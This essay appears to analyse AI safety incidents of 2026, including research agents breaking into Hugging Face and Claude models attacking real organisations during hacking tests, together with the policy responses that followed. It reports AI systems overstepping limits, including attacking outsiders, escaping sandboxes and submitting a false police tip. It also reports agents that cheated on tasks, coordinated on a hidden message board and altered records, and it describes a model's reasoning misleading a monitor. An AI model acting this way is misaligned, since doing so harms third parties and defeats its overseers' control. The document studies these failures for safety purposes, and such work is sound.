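Nobody had told the agents to attack an outside company. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and OpenAI traced the model's behaviour partly to impossible tasks. The test had 898 problems, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the problems that agents discussed in their messages. Most of the agents had already obtained the answer they needed by cheating. They wrongly believed that the scoring also checked how they had found it, so they kept attacking Hugging Face for days without raising their scores. Some agents refused to take part. One paused because it judged the attack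 unauthorised, but went ahead when another agent posted "GO".

Smaller warnings preceded the incident that OpenAI calls a "warning shot". An agent left the first message on 12 May, and another agent reached the internet two weeks later. An OpenAI team noticed both behaviours in late May. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out the shared service, but the leaders who handled the outage did not know about the message board. Staff rebuilt the service, unintentionally erasing the messages, and restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents had set up a new board. As with the stuck valve at Davis-Besse, people inside the organisation had seen the precursor, but the information did not reach those who could have acted on it.

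Small failures came before the large one, as defenders of trial and error expect, but noticing them did not prevent it. OpenAI already had software that scans models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but had not applied it to these tests. The company estimates that the current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

### Break-ins by other companies' models

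OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own test records. Nine days later, Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations, and it urged other developers to search their test records too. Babcock & Wilcox had been much less open about its sticking valves.

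In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, Anthropic added a fourth case. All four happened during hacking exercises built by the same outside company. Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but someone had left the connection open by mistake.

The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious program to a public software library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used passwords leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to its fictional target's, downloaded users' data and deleted records. A third model, built for internal research, broke into outsiders' accounts but stopped when it concluded that they were real. When Anthropic reran the exercise from earlier points, the model usually carried on, so the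 company thinks the stop may have been luck. In the fourth case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abandon its task.

Anthropic changed its mind about the cause of the incidents. In July it described them as closer to operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. Its researchers then reran the Mythos 5 exercise with clearer evidence that the systems were real. The model's behavior barely changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now blames biased reasoning, in which the model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing, and recklessness in pursuit of a task. If Anthropic had kept its July explanation, it would have closed the internet connection and left these faults in the model.

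Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking exercise, as it routinely did at the time. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute no longer gives models internet access as standard.

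*OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (eWeek) reports that Meta disclosed a similar case. Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had entered real companies' systems during tests, and *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (Indian Express, 2026) puts the number of companies at three. By then four of the leading American developers had admitted to the same kind of failure, so carelessness at one company cannot explain it.

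### How long the failures went unnoticed

The least harmful case took one of the longest to come to light. On 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. The model reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and submitted a form suggesting it might have information about one of them. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to detectives. Police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police criticised the company for taking two months to report it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

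Anthropic disclosed other cases along with the tip, some on American government websites. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic judges that they had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the break-ins. That seems fair, but the harm in Philadelphia was so small because of a spam filter.

| Event | When it happened | Who noticed, and when |
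|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents leave messages and reach the internet | From 12 May | An OpenAI team in late May, but not the leaders who handled the July outage |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | From 10 July | Hugging Face, which disclosed it on 16 July; OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems | January | Anthropic, in August |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sends a false tip | 18 July | Anthropic, which told the police on 7 October |

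According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it but not whose, and it reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Hugging Face had detected the attack before OpenAI did. Anthropic did not find its January case until August, partly because its first search, of about 141,000 test records, left some out. It then searched roughly 481 million and found nothing else as severe, which is reassuring, at least about its own models.

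The Washington Examiner reports that some of OpenAI's agents tried to delete or alter records, but Anthropic found that Claude never tried to hide what it had done in the four break-ins. Anthropic also found that one of its newer monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 break-in, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed the problem either. A developer that relies on a model's reasoning to catch misbehaviour can be misled by a model that reasons badly, even if the model does not intend to deceive.

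The events of 2026 therefore support the claim that AI gives survivable warnings, at least for now. They give less support to the claim that people will notice the warnings in time, because several were visible for weeks or months to anyone who looked in the right place.

### Laws that came first

Three American states had acted before these events became public. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 and in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish their safety frameworks, protects whistleblowers and gives companies 15 days to report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE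 Act* (2026).

The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 in July 2026, the month of the Hugging Face attack, but the law was almost certainly not a response to it. The Illinois legislature normally finishes its regular session at the end of May, so the bill had probably passed before anyone outside OpenAI knew of its agents' behaviour. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028.

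These laws are further evidence that legislators do not always wait for a disaster. But the duties they impose are fairly light, and California's law did not prevent the summer's failures. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May to show how it meets the Californian law and European rules, covers models released to outside users and only "in some cases" models used internally. Most of the attack on Hugging Face came from an internal model during a test. The framework may have formally applied to that model, because the internal cases it covers concern systems that get around human oversight, but publishing it did not lead OpenAI to monitor the tests that went wrong.

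### What the companies changed

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. The company also extended its monitoring, which adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Fortune (2026) reported that the system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting dangerous activity, and that staff must then stop the run unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

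These steps address what went wrong in July quite directly. OpenAI now monitors the kind of test it had left unwatched, and has clearer rules about who must respond to a warning and who can stop a run. It has also begun to reward models for recognising a broken task and stopping safely. But OpenAI attributes the new safeguards both to the incident and to the capabilities of Astra, the model it was about to release, so it might have tightened some controls that summer even if no agent had escaped.

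Anthropic tightened its controls before any failures had come to light. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company froze changes to its training tasks for about a month in April because tasks that rewarded cheating were arriving faster than staff could check them. It flagged more than 10% of the tasks as faulty. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. But the company admits that this effort overlooked tests, especially those run by outside companies.

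After the break-ins, Anthropic paused hacking tests and its riskier training for a time. Outside testers must now verify that the sandbox is sealed, check that each task can be solved, state what the model may not touch, and monitor it. To investigate the cause, Anthropic's researchers trained a model on 80 tasks that rewarded cheating. In simulations, that model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, while the company's ordinary models misbehaved less. The company suspects that flawed training tasks contributed to the real incidents, but it has not shown that they were the main cause.

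A month after OpenAI announced its first pause, another of its research models escaped a restricted training environment on 20 September. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the company's kill switch failed. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models from that day until 1 October, and TechSpot says that OpenAI's incident report attributes the pause to the escape. OpenAI had just disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites during the summer, so many readers would have connected the pause with that disclosure. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* presents the two together.

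The second escape is evidence that the August measures were incomplete. But OpenAI says the pause began on the day of the escape, whereas in July its agents had been inside Hugging Face's systems for about a week before its own alarm went off. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes further fixes. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

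On 28 September, OpenAI also announced that it was delaying a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that against unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI had identified persistence on impossible tasks as one of the causes of the Hugging Face attack, so it seems to have applied a lesson from one model to the next. This is also the hardest of OpenAI's decisions to dismiss as publicity, since companies seldom announce that a product has failed their own tests.

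Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September for AI development to slow down. In that month's report on the break-ins, Anthropic says it supports "a coordinated, verifiable approach to pacing frontier AI development" because researchers cannot yet reliably find a model's most worrying behaviour before release. The call is for an agreement among companies and governments, and does not commit Anthropic to stop on its own. In August, Anthropic had argued that its existing safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

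### The Accord and the Paris Call

President Trump met AI executives in Washington on 29 September, the day after OpenAI announced its delay. The meeting produced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (Reuters, 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

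An outside auditor could have discovered that OpenAI was not monitoring its hacking tests. The new auditors' access and the standards will determine whether they look for such gaps. Beaumont links the September meeting to pressure on companies over how people can abuse their models, but measures against abuse would do little about a model that attacks somebody without being asked.

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Sharing alerts could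 be useful, since Anthropic began its search only after hearing about OpenAI's case.

| Measure | Date | Binding | Connection with the summer's incidents | Effect on their causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force January 2026 | Yes | None, since it came first | Some, through published frameworks and incident reports |
| New York's RAISE Act | In force January 2027 | Yes | None, since it came first | Some, through faster reports |
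| Illinois's SB 315 | Signed July 2026 | Yes | Almost certainly none | Possibly large, if auditors examine internal tests |
| OpenAI's first pause | August | No | OpenAI cites Hugging Face and Astra's capabilities | Direct |
| OpenAI's second pause | 20 September to 1 October | No | OpenAI cites a new escape | Direct |
| Delay of GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September | No | OpenAI cites similar behaviour | Direct, but for one model |
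| Amodei's call and Anthropic's support for pacing | September | No | Anthropic cites its own break-ins | Indirect, by allowing time for research |
| White House Accord | 29 September | No | It followed them, amid pressure over misuse | Depends on the auditors' access |
| Paris Call | 9 November | No | It followed them and provides for alerts | Small |

### Two ways to read the response

The speed of OpenAI's response gives some reason for hope. The company stopped some of its most valuable work within weeks of an incident that did no known lasting harm, and it held back a model two months later. American medicine took eight years to respond to the Harvard study of deaths in hospitals. Fierce competitors also told each other and the public about embarrassing failures. METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research investigated the attack on Hugging Face and published their own report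 on the same day as OpenAI. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR and three other outside groups would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company.

The three binding measures in the table all came before the incidents became public, and the six later ones are all voluntary. Competition also continued. In August, Axios wrote of the two leading companies that "neither is stopping". On 1 September, six days after publishing its account of the attack, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability, meaning that it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. By 11 September Astra was on sale as GPT-6 Astra, and so many people were using it that OpenAI had stopped accepting new customers for its $200 subscription,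 according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. OpenAI released a successor to the shelved model in November.

The sceptic is right about governments, although four and a half months is a short time to pass a law. Congress took longer after the elixir deaths. Governments moved about that fast after Chernobyl, but that accident did far more damage than the theft of some private data from Hugging Face. Because the theft did only modest harm, the limited political response to it does not show how governments would respond to something worse.

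The evidence on the companies favours the hopeful reading, within limits. They changed how they run the tests that had failed, and made some sacrifices to do so, but their repairs have mostly addressed the kind of failure that had just happened. OpenAI strengthened its test environments in August, and the September escape happened during training. Anthropic had concentrated on hacking tests, and then found that an ordinary exercise on the web had produced a false police tip. It responded by cutting off live web access for all its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). Learning from failures in this way works as long as each new failure is about as small as the last.

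OpenAI now asks for more than voluntary measures. In October, its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* cited the Hugging Face attack as a reason for governments to impose safety and security requirements on developers. OpenAI has also proposed that companies be required to document the safety of a training run before continuing it. A company that has already paid for such precautions has a commercial reason to want its rivals to pay for them too, but that does not make the rules less useful.

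### What the next two years would have to show

The Accord will provide the earliest evidence. If all six companies have hired auditors by the new year, they will have kept a promise, but the auditors' powers matter more than their appointment. The sceptical reading would be much weaker if an auditor published a finding that a company disliked and the company delayed a model because of it. The outside groups working inside OpenAI could provide a similar test.

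The number of reported incidents will be a poor measure of progress, because better monitoring finds more of them, just as closer reading of hospital records found more injuries. Two better measures would be how long each failure went unnoticed and whether the developer or the victim noticed it. In 2026 the delays ranged from days to months. If developers have learned, they should be catching most failures within hours by 2028, including failures in training and in tests that outsiders run.

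The causes should also become less common in stronger models. Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 break-in as a simulation and found that Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The newer models took such action only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true, so Anthropic is cautious about what the figures mean for real systems. A continued fall would be encouraging if independent researchers also found it in situations the developers had not trained the models to handle.

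It will be harder to tell whether companies would slow down without a recent embarrassment. One of OpenAI's pauses lasted two weeks and the other eleven days, and both followed an escape. If a company held back its best model for several months because of a test result, while a competitor was ahead, that would be a stronger sign of change. KQED reports that OpenAI expects to pause again, which may provide more evidence.

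Legislators will have to decide whether to make any of the companies' voluntary commitments legally binding. New York will start receiving incident reports in 2027, and the first Illinois audits are due in 2028. The incidents of 2026 will have contributed to lasting reform if both states enforce their laws and Congress or other legislatures add rules for models that companies use only internally. If the commitments stay voluntary and another developer's unmonitored test leads to a break-in, companies will have failed to act on the warning from 2026.

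## Whether safety practice can work before anything has failed

After the break-ins and escapes of 2026, AI developers mostly repaired whatever had just failed. Finding faults before they do damage requires other methods, which engineers in older industries have used for decades. For example, a company about to sell an AI agent that writes and runs software for other businesses could use these methods to find out what might go wrong before the sale.

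### Looking for failures in advance

Hazard analysis starts from the losses the company wants to prevent, such as its agent stealing a stranger's data. Analysts then look for hazards, which are conditions that could lead to such a loss but have not done so yet. One example would be an agent that holds a working password to a network it has no reason to enter. Engineers either redesign the system so that the hazard can't arise, or add a control that returns the system to a safe state.

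*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) points out that ordinary testing shows only whether a component does what its designers specified, while accidents can happen even when every component does. It cites an American program that chose patients for extra care using past spending as its measure of need. Black patients spend far less on care for the same conditions, so the program underestimated how ill they were. Its developers had worried about bias but did not see that this measure would produce it.

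Probabilistic risk assessment, the method behind the Reactor Safety Study, quantifies hazards. Kroll and colleagues complain that organisations often accept a low failure rate from a component's own manufacturer and then ignore the danger.

Near-miss reporting gives analysts real events to study. Staff describe what nearly went wrong, and analysts look for the cause and share the lesson with everyone who runs a similar system. Staff have to be willing to report their own mistakes, so many schemes promise not to punish those who do.

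Before a company has a finished model and a launch date, it can also set thresholds for which test results will oblige it to add safeguards or stop. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "High" level of a dangerous ability must have safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them even during development. An internal advisory group recommends which safeguards to require, but the company's leaders can reject its advice.

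Outside auditors do not work for the managers planning the launch. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for auditors to verify developers' safety claims using non-public information. The auditors would examine the whole organisation, including models that only its staff use, because a model can cause harm without going on sale.

### A short safety case for an AI agent

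A safety case combines the results of these methods into one argument. For the imaginary agent, the main claim might be that the chance of an unnoticed break-in during its first six months on sale is below 5%. The company expects the agent to do 600,000 jobs in that time. All the numbers here are invented.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent tries to break into an outside system about once in 10,000 jobs | Two attempts in 20,000 simulated jobs, some of them impossible | It tries much more often in real jobs |
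| The sandbox stops 99% of attempts | Hired hackers launch 1,000 attacks from inside it, and ten get out | The agent finds a way out that the hackers missed |
| The monitor catches 95% of those that get out | Staff stage 200 break-ins, and it catches 190 | It misses break-ins that resemble the agent's own |

The expected number of unnoticed break-ins in six months is then

600,000 × 1/10,000 × 1/100 × 1/20 = 0.03

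which means about a 3% chance of at least one, so the claim holds.

The first row is the weakest. The hackers attack the real sandbox and the staff test the real monitor, but a simulated job differs from a real one, and the agent may be able to tell. Anthropic acknowledges this limitation in its *Risk Report* (2026), where it says that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

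The company could check by running a closely watched trial on real jobs. If it found that the agent tried to break in once in every 1,000 jobs, the expected number of unnoticed break-ins would rise to 0.3 and the chance of at least one to about 26%. The case for release would then fail, and the company would have to delay or add another safeguard.

The multiplication also assumes that the safeguards fail independently. An attempt clever enough to escape the sandbox might also get past the monitor. If the monitor missed half the escapes instead of one in 20, the chance would again be about 26%. Something similar happened in the Mythos 5 break-in, where the reasoning that led the model to continue also misled the monitor that Anthropic later tried on it.

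A written case also helps a company decide what to report. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes that developers write such a case before releasing a frontier model, then treat any event that weakens one of its claims as an incident. They would have to tell a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it. If the imaginary agent attacked the sandbox 50 times in its first week and never got out, the company would have to report the attacks because they would weaken the first claim, even though they harmed nobody. Ortega's scheme covers only publicly released models, so it would have missed most of the break-ins of 2026, which happened during tests.

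Safety cases can fail when their writers already believe the system is safe. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer had recently completed a safety case for it. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the safety case had missed the danger that led to the fire, and that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades.

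### What aviation learned from crashes

Aviation is the best test of these methods because it has used nearly all of them and its worst failures are easy to count. For a long time, the industry learned mainly from crashes. Higgins notes in *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation* that the Wright brothers had their first accident on the day of their first flight, and that about 185,000 people have since died in civilian aviation accidents. After pilots forgot to lower the landing gear and crashed, the industry installed alarms to remind them.

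On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner descending towards Dulles airport, near Washington, hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood how low the controller's clearance allowed them to fly. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. Three years later, after a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, the reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, similarly failed to warn other plants.

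The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to an agency that could take away their licences. In 1976 NASA, which had no power to punish them, took over running it. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send NASA accounts of what went wrong. Analysts remove the names, look for hazards and send out alerts. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, though not for crimes or accidents. NASA has received more than two million reports. Because people choose whether to report, the totals can't show how common a problem is, but a single report can reveal a problem nobody had considered.

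The next large change also followed crashes, of two American airliners in 1996, which killed 340 people. A presidential commission then called for an 80% cut in the rate of fatal accidents within ten years. In 1997 airlines, unions, manufacturers and government agencies formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team. According to Higgins, its members agreed early on that airlines would not compete on safety and would share their data. Investigators had long used flight recorders to explain crashes, but analysts now also check recordings from ordinary flights for warning signs, such as planes approaching a runway too fast or badly lined up.

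According to the FAA, the risk of dying on an American commercial flight fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. The FAA credits new aircraft and new regulations as well as the team's work, and nobody has cleanly separated their effects. Fatal crashes are also so rare that one more or one fewer changes the figure noticeably. But the improvement lasted, and from February 2009 until January 2025, no crash of an American passenger airline killed more than one person.

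This is good evidence that an industry can find hazards without waiting for each one to kill someone, but weaker evidence that it can start doing so without a disaster, because aviation adopted both the reporting scheme and the shared data only after people had died.

### The Boeing 737 MAX and the Washington collision

Boeing designed the 737 MAX with software that could push the nose down without any action by the pilots. The software relied on one sensor at a time, and Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction and correct it within seconds. Kroll and colleagues write that business pressure led the company to suppress many safety activities. Boeing told regulators that the system's good record in a military tanker was enough evidence, but the version in the MAX differed in important ways that Boeing did not tell pilots about.

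On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor set off the software on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. An off-duty pilot was in the cockpit, and the crew switched off the motor that was moving the tail and landed safely. Their written report left out important details. The next day another crew flew the same aircraft and crashed, killing 189 people.

In December 2018, FAA analysts estimated that, without a fix, a flaw in the Boeing 737 MAX could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. A second MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157 people, and regulators around the world grounded the aircraft.

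Boeing and the FAA had used most of the methods described here. But the hazard analysis rested on an untested assumption about pilots, and the FAA did not act decisively on an alarming risk estimate. The FAA had also delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees, which made the audit much less independent than it looked. Shared flight data could have revealed little about the software before the first crash because so few of the aircraft had flown. A new AI model also starts with little operating data, and there is much less time to collect it.

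On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people and ending a long run of safe years. Warnings had been accumulating for some time. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, examined records from October 2021 to December 2024 and found 85 occasions near the airport when a helicopter and an airliner had come within 1,500 feet of each other horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The FAA had this information before the collision but had not moved the helicopter route.

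The Army's own investigation blamed the midair collision in Washington, DC, on many systemic breakdowns, according to ABC News' *Army finds systemic failures behind DC midair collision* (2026). Ryan (2026), in *NTSB*, reports that more than a year and a half after the collision, the board judged 11 of the FAA's 33 responses to its recommendations unacceptable, including the FAA's position on requiring equipment that shows pilots the aircraft around them. Collecting reports of near misses protects people only if someone has the duty and authority to act on them.

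### Manheim's obstacles, three years later

AI companies had few of aviation's safety habits in 2023, when David Manheim, a risk researcher, published *Building a Culture of Safety for AI*. He argued that audits and standards help organisations that already care about safety, but become box-ticking in those that don't. He doubted that AI companies would come to care in the way organisations usually do. A pilot who ignores a hazard is also in danger from it, but the people who build AI models seldom suffer from the models' failures, and many of the failures they fear are rare or far in the future.

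Manheim also observed that a safety culture usually requires agreement about the risks, which AI lacked, and AI researchers still disagree widely. Kroll and colleagues reject the idea of AI as a disaster in itself because they think it distracts people from how harm arises in real systems. Brundage and colleagues include misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models and data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. Auditors can use this broad list to decide where to look, but it does not settle which danger matters most. Leading developers agree more than the researchers do. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risk that agents inside the companies could escape control.

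Most safety cultures also grow out of routines, such as checklists and drills, and Manheim thought few AI risks suited them. This obstacle has weakened the most. OpenAI's strongest models now continually test the barriers meant to contain them, which is a kind of permanent drill, and Anthropic has begun to publish regular risk reports. But people can come to follow a routine for its own sake. Kroll and colleagues call much of the auditing and documentation of AI models "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals", since nobody has shown that it makes anyone safer.

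The last obstacle was inherited norms. Manheim thought AI companies had learned from start-ups to value speed, and from universities to publish openly without considering the harm that might follow. The pressure for speed remains, as the competition of 2026 showed. The leading companies have largely given up that openness, and now guard their methods so closely that outsiders struggle to check their safety claims.

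### Reporting AI's near misses

The AI industry has no equivalent of NASA's scheme. Higgins suggests giving every AI product a button for reporting unsafe results to both the company and a shared safety organisation. Developers already have something like flight recorders, because they can keep a transcript of everything an agent does. Anthropic discovered three break-ins by its models by searching transcripts of past tests. A shared system would require companies to show such transcripts to outsiders, or at least to search them as Anthropic did and publish what they find.

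Existing laws mostly apply only after harm has occurred. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) find that California's law treats the theft of a model's weights as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. By then the thieves could have had the model for months. The researchers contrast this with the World Health Organization's rule that governments must report even a single case of smallpox. They propose that AI companies likewise report certain events immediately, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon.

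The researchers tested their own eight criteria on ten real or constructed cases. Five qualified for an international response and two for an alert. The other three were discarded, including an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, which the researchers themselves label a near miss. Rules that catch near misses are evidently hard to write, even for people who set out to catch them.

Their criteria performed better on harms that look minor one at a time. xAI's chatbot Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images of people an hour at the peak, and the researchers caught the case only by assessing the images together. They recommend that regulators also watch for abnormal changes in the rate of a continuing harm, as banks do with fraud. Hospitals could have monitored harm this way long before 1999.

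### Safety cases and outside review in AI

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed in September 2026 that safety documentation be required during training. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability, which makes rigorous arguments harder than in aviation or nuclear power. By November OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. It adopted the method within four months of the attack on Hugging Face, much as Britain required safety cases offshore after Piper Alpha.

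Anthropic had started assessing the risk of sabotage by its models before their break-ins came to light. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk that the models' misaligned actions would contribute to a catastrophe to be "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic wrote a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and METR (2026) reviewed it in March. Neither organization knew then that an early version of the model had broken into outside systems in January. Anthropic's records already contained this evidence, the most relevant to both assessments, but the company did not discover it until August.

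Anthropic's August 2026 report is much closer to a full safety case. Its section on misalignment makes eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from the misalignment Anthropic knows about. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its estimate of this risk from "very low" to "low" and went eleven months without noticing a gap in its screening for chemical and biological dangers.

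METR published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) on 20 October. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

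This kind of judgement becomes outdated as models improve. The stuck valve at Davis-Besse did no serious harm partly because the reactor was running at low power, so the outcome gave no reason to expect the same at full power. If today's models are safe because their abilities are limited, Anthropic needs stronger evidence about its safeguards before it builds models without those limits.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but let METR publish these criticisms without removing anything. Under a later arrangement that began on 15 October, six METR staff had nearly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk team, and Anthropic had no veto over publication of their risk analysis, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

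Their first results showed both the value and the limits of closer access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concerns the danger of AI speeding up AI research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic had also updated its threshold for this danger since its previous report. A threshold binds a company much less if the company can revise it and decides whether a model has crossed it. OpenAI has also been rewriting its rules and acknowledged in August that they were out of date, according to eWeek.

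The public can't check much of METR's reasoning and has to trust its judgement. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason, which may be a good one, was that the material might help other developers move faster.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff, is socially too close to the people it assesses, and keeps its access only as long as Anthropic allows. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Dario Amodei had compared METR's arrangement with Anthropic to regulators placing supervisors inside banks, but those supervisors have legal powers that METR lacks. The nuclear industry's inspectors at INPO also lacked legal powers, but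 they were backed by the NRC.

Even so, outside review has already had one useful result. Anthropic found its January break-in, which its first internal search had missed, while collecting records to share with METR, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). But METR's pilot in February and March included OpenAI, and two months later OpenAI's agents began leaving one another messages and no one stopped them.

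Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance and treat the first as the best current practice. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. Brundage now works for an organisation that promotes such audits, and some of his co-authors work at METR, so they have an interest in the idea. But they also propose holding auditors accountable through a government-backed body that could withdraw their accreditation. They would have audit findings lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, which would suit a judgement like METR's.

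### What would show that the methods work for AI

Developers could publish a list of hazards before each release, so that outsiders could later count how many of the model's failures were on it. If most of the serious failures over several years were on these lists and already had safeguards in place, hazard analysis would have proved useful. A developer could pass this test by listing every possible hazard, so developers would also have to rank the hazards, as Shell did on its chart.

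A company can check the numbers in its safety case in the same way. The imaginary company expected about 60 attempted break-ins in six months. If its logs showed 600, its simulated jobs would be a poor guide to real ones, and the company would know this even if the sandbox had stopped every attempt.

Researchers can test auditors by hiding a flaw in a model and asking them to find it. Anthropic tried this in 2025 with a model it had trained to pursue a hidden aim. Three of four teams discovered the aim, and the team that failed had no access to the model's weights or training data. The result supports giving auditors that access. However, a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arises by itself, and a more capable model might conceal its flaws better.

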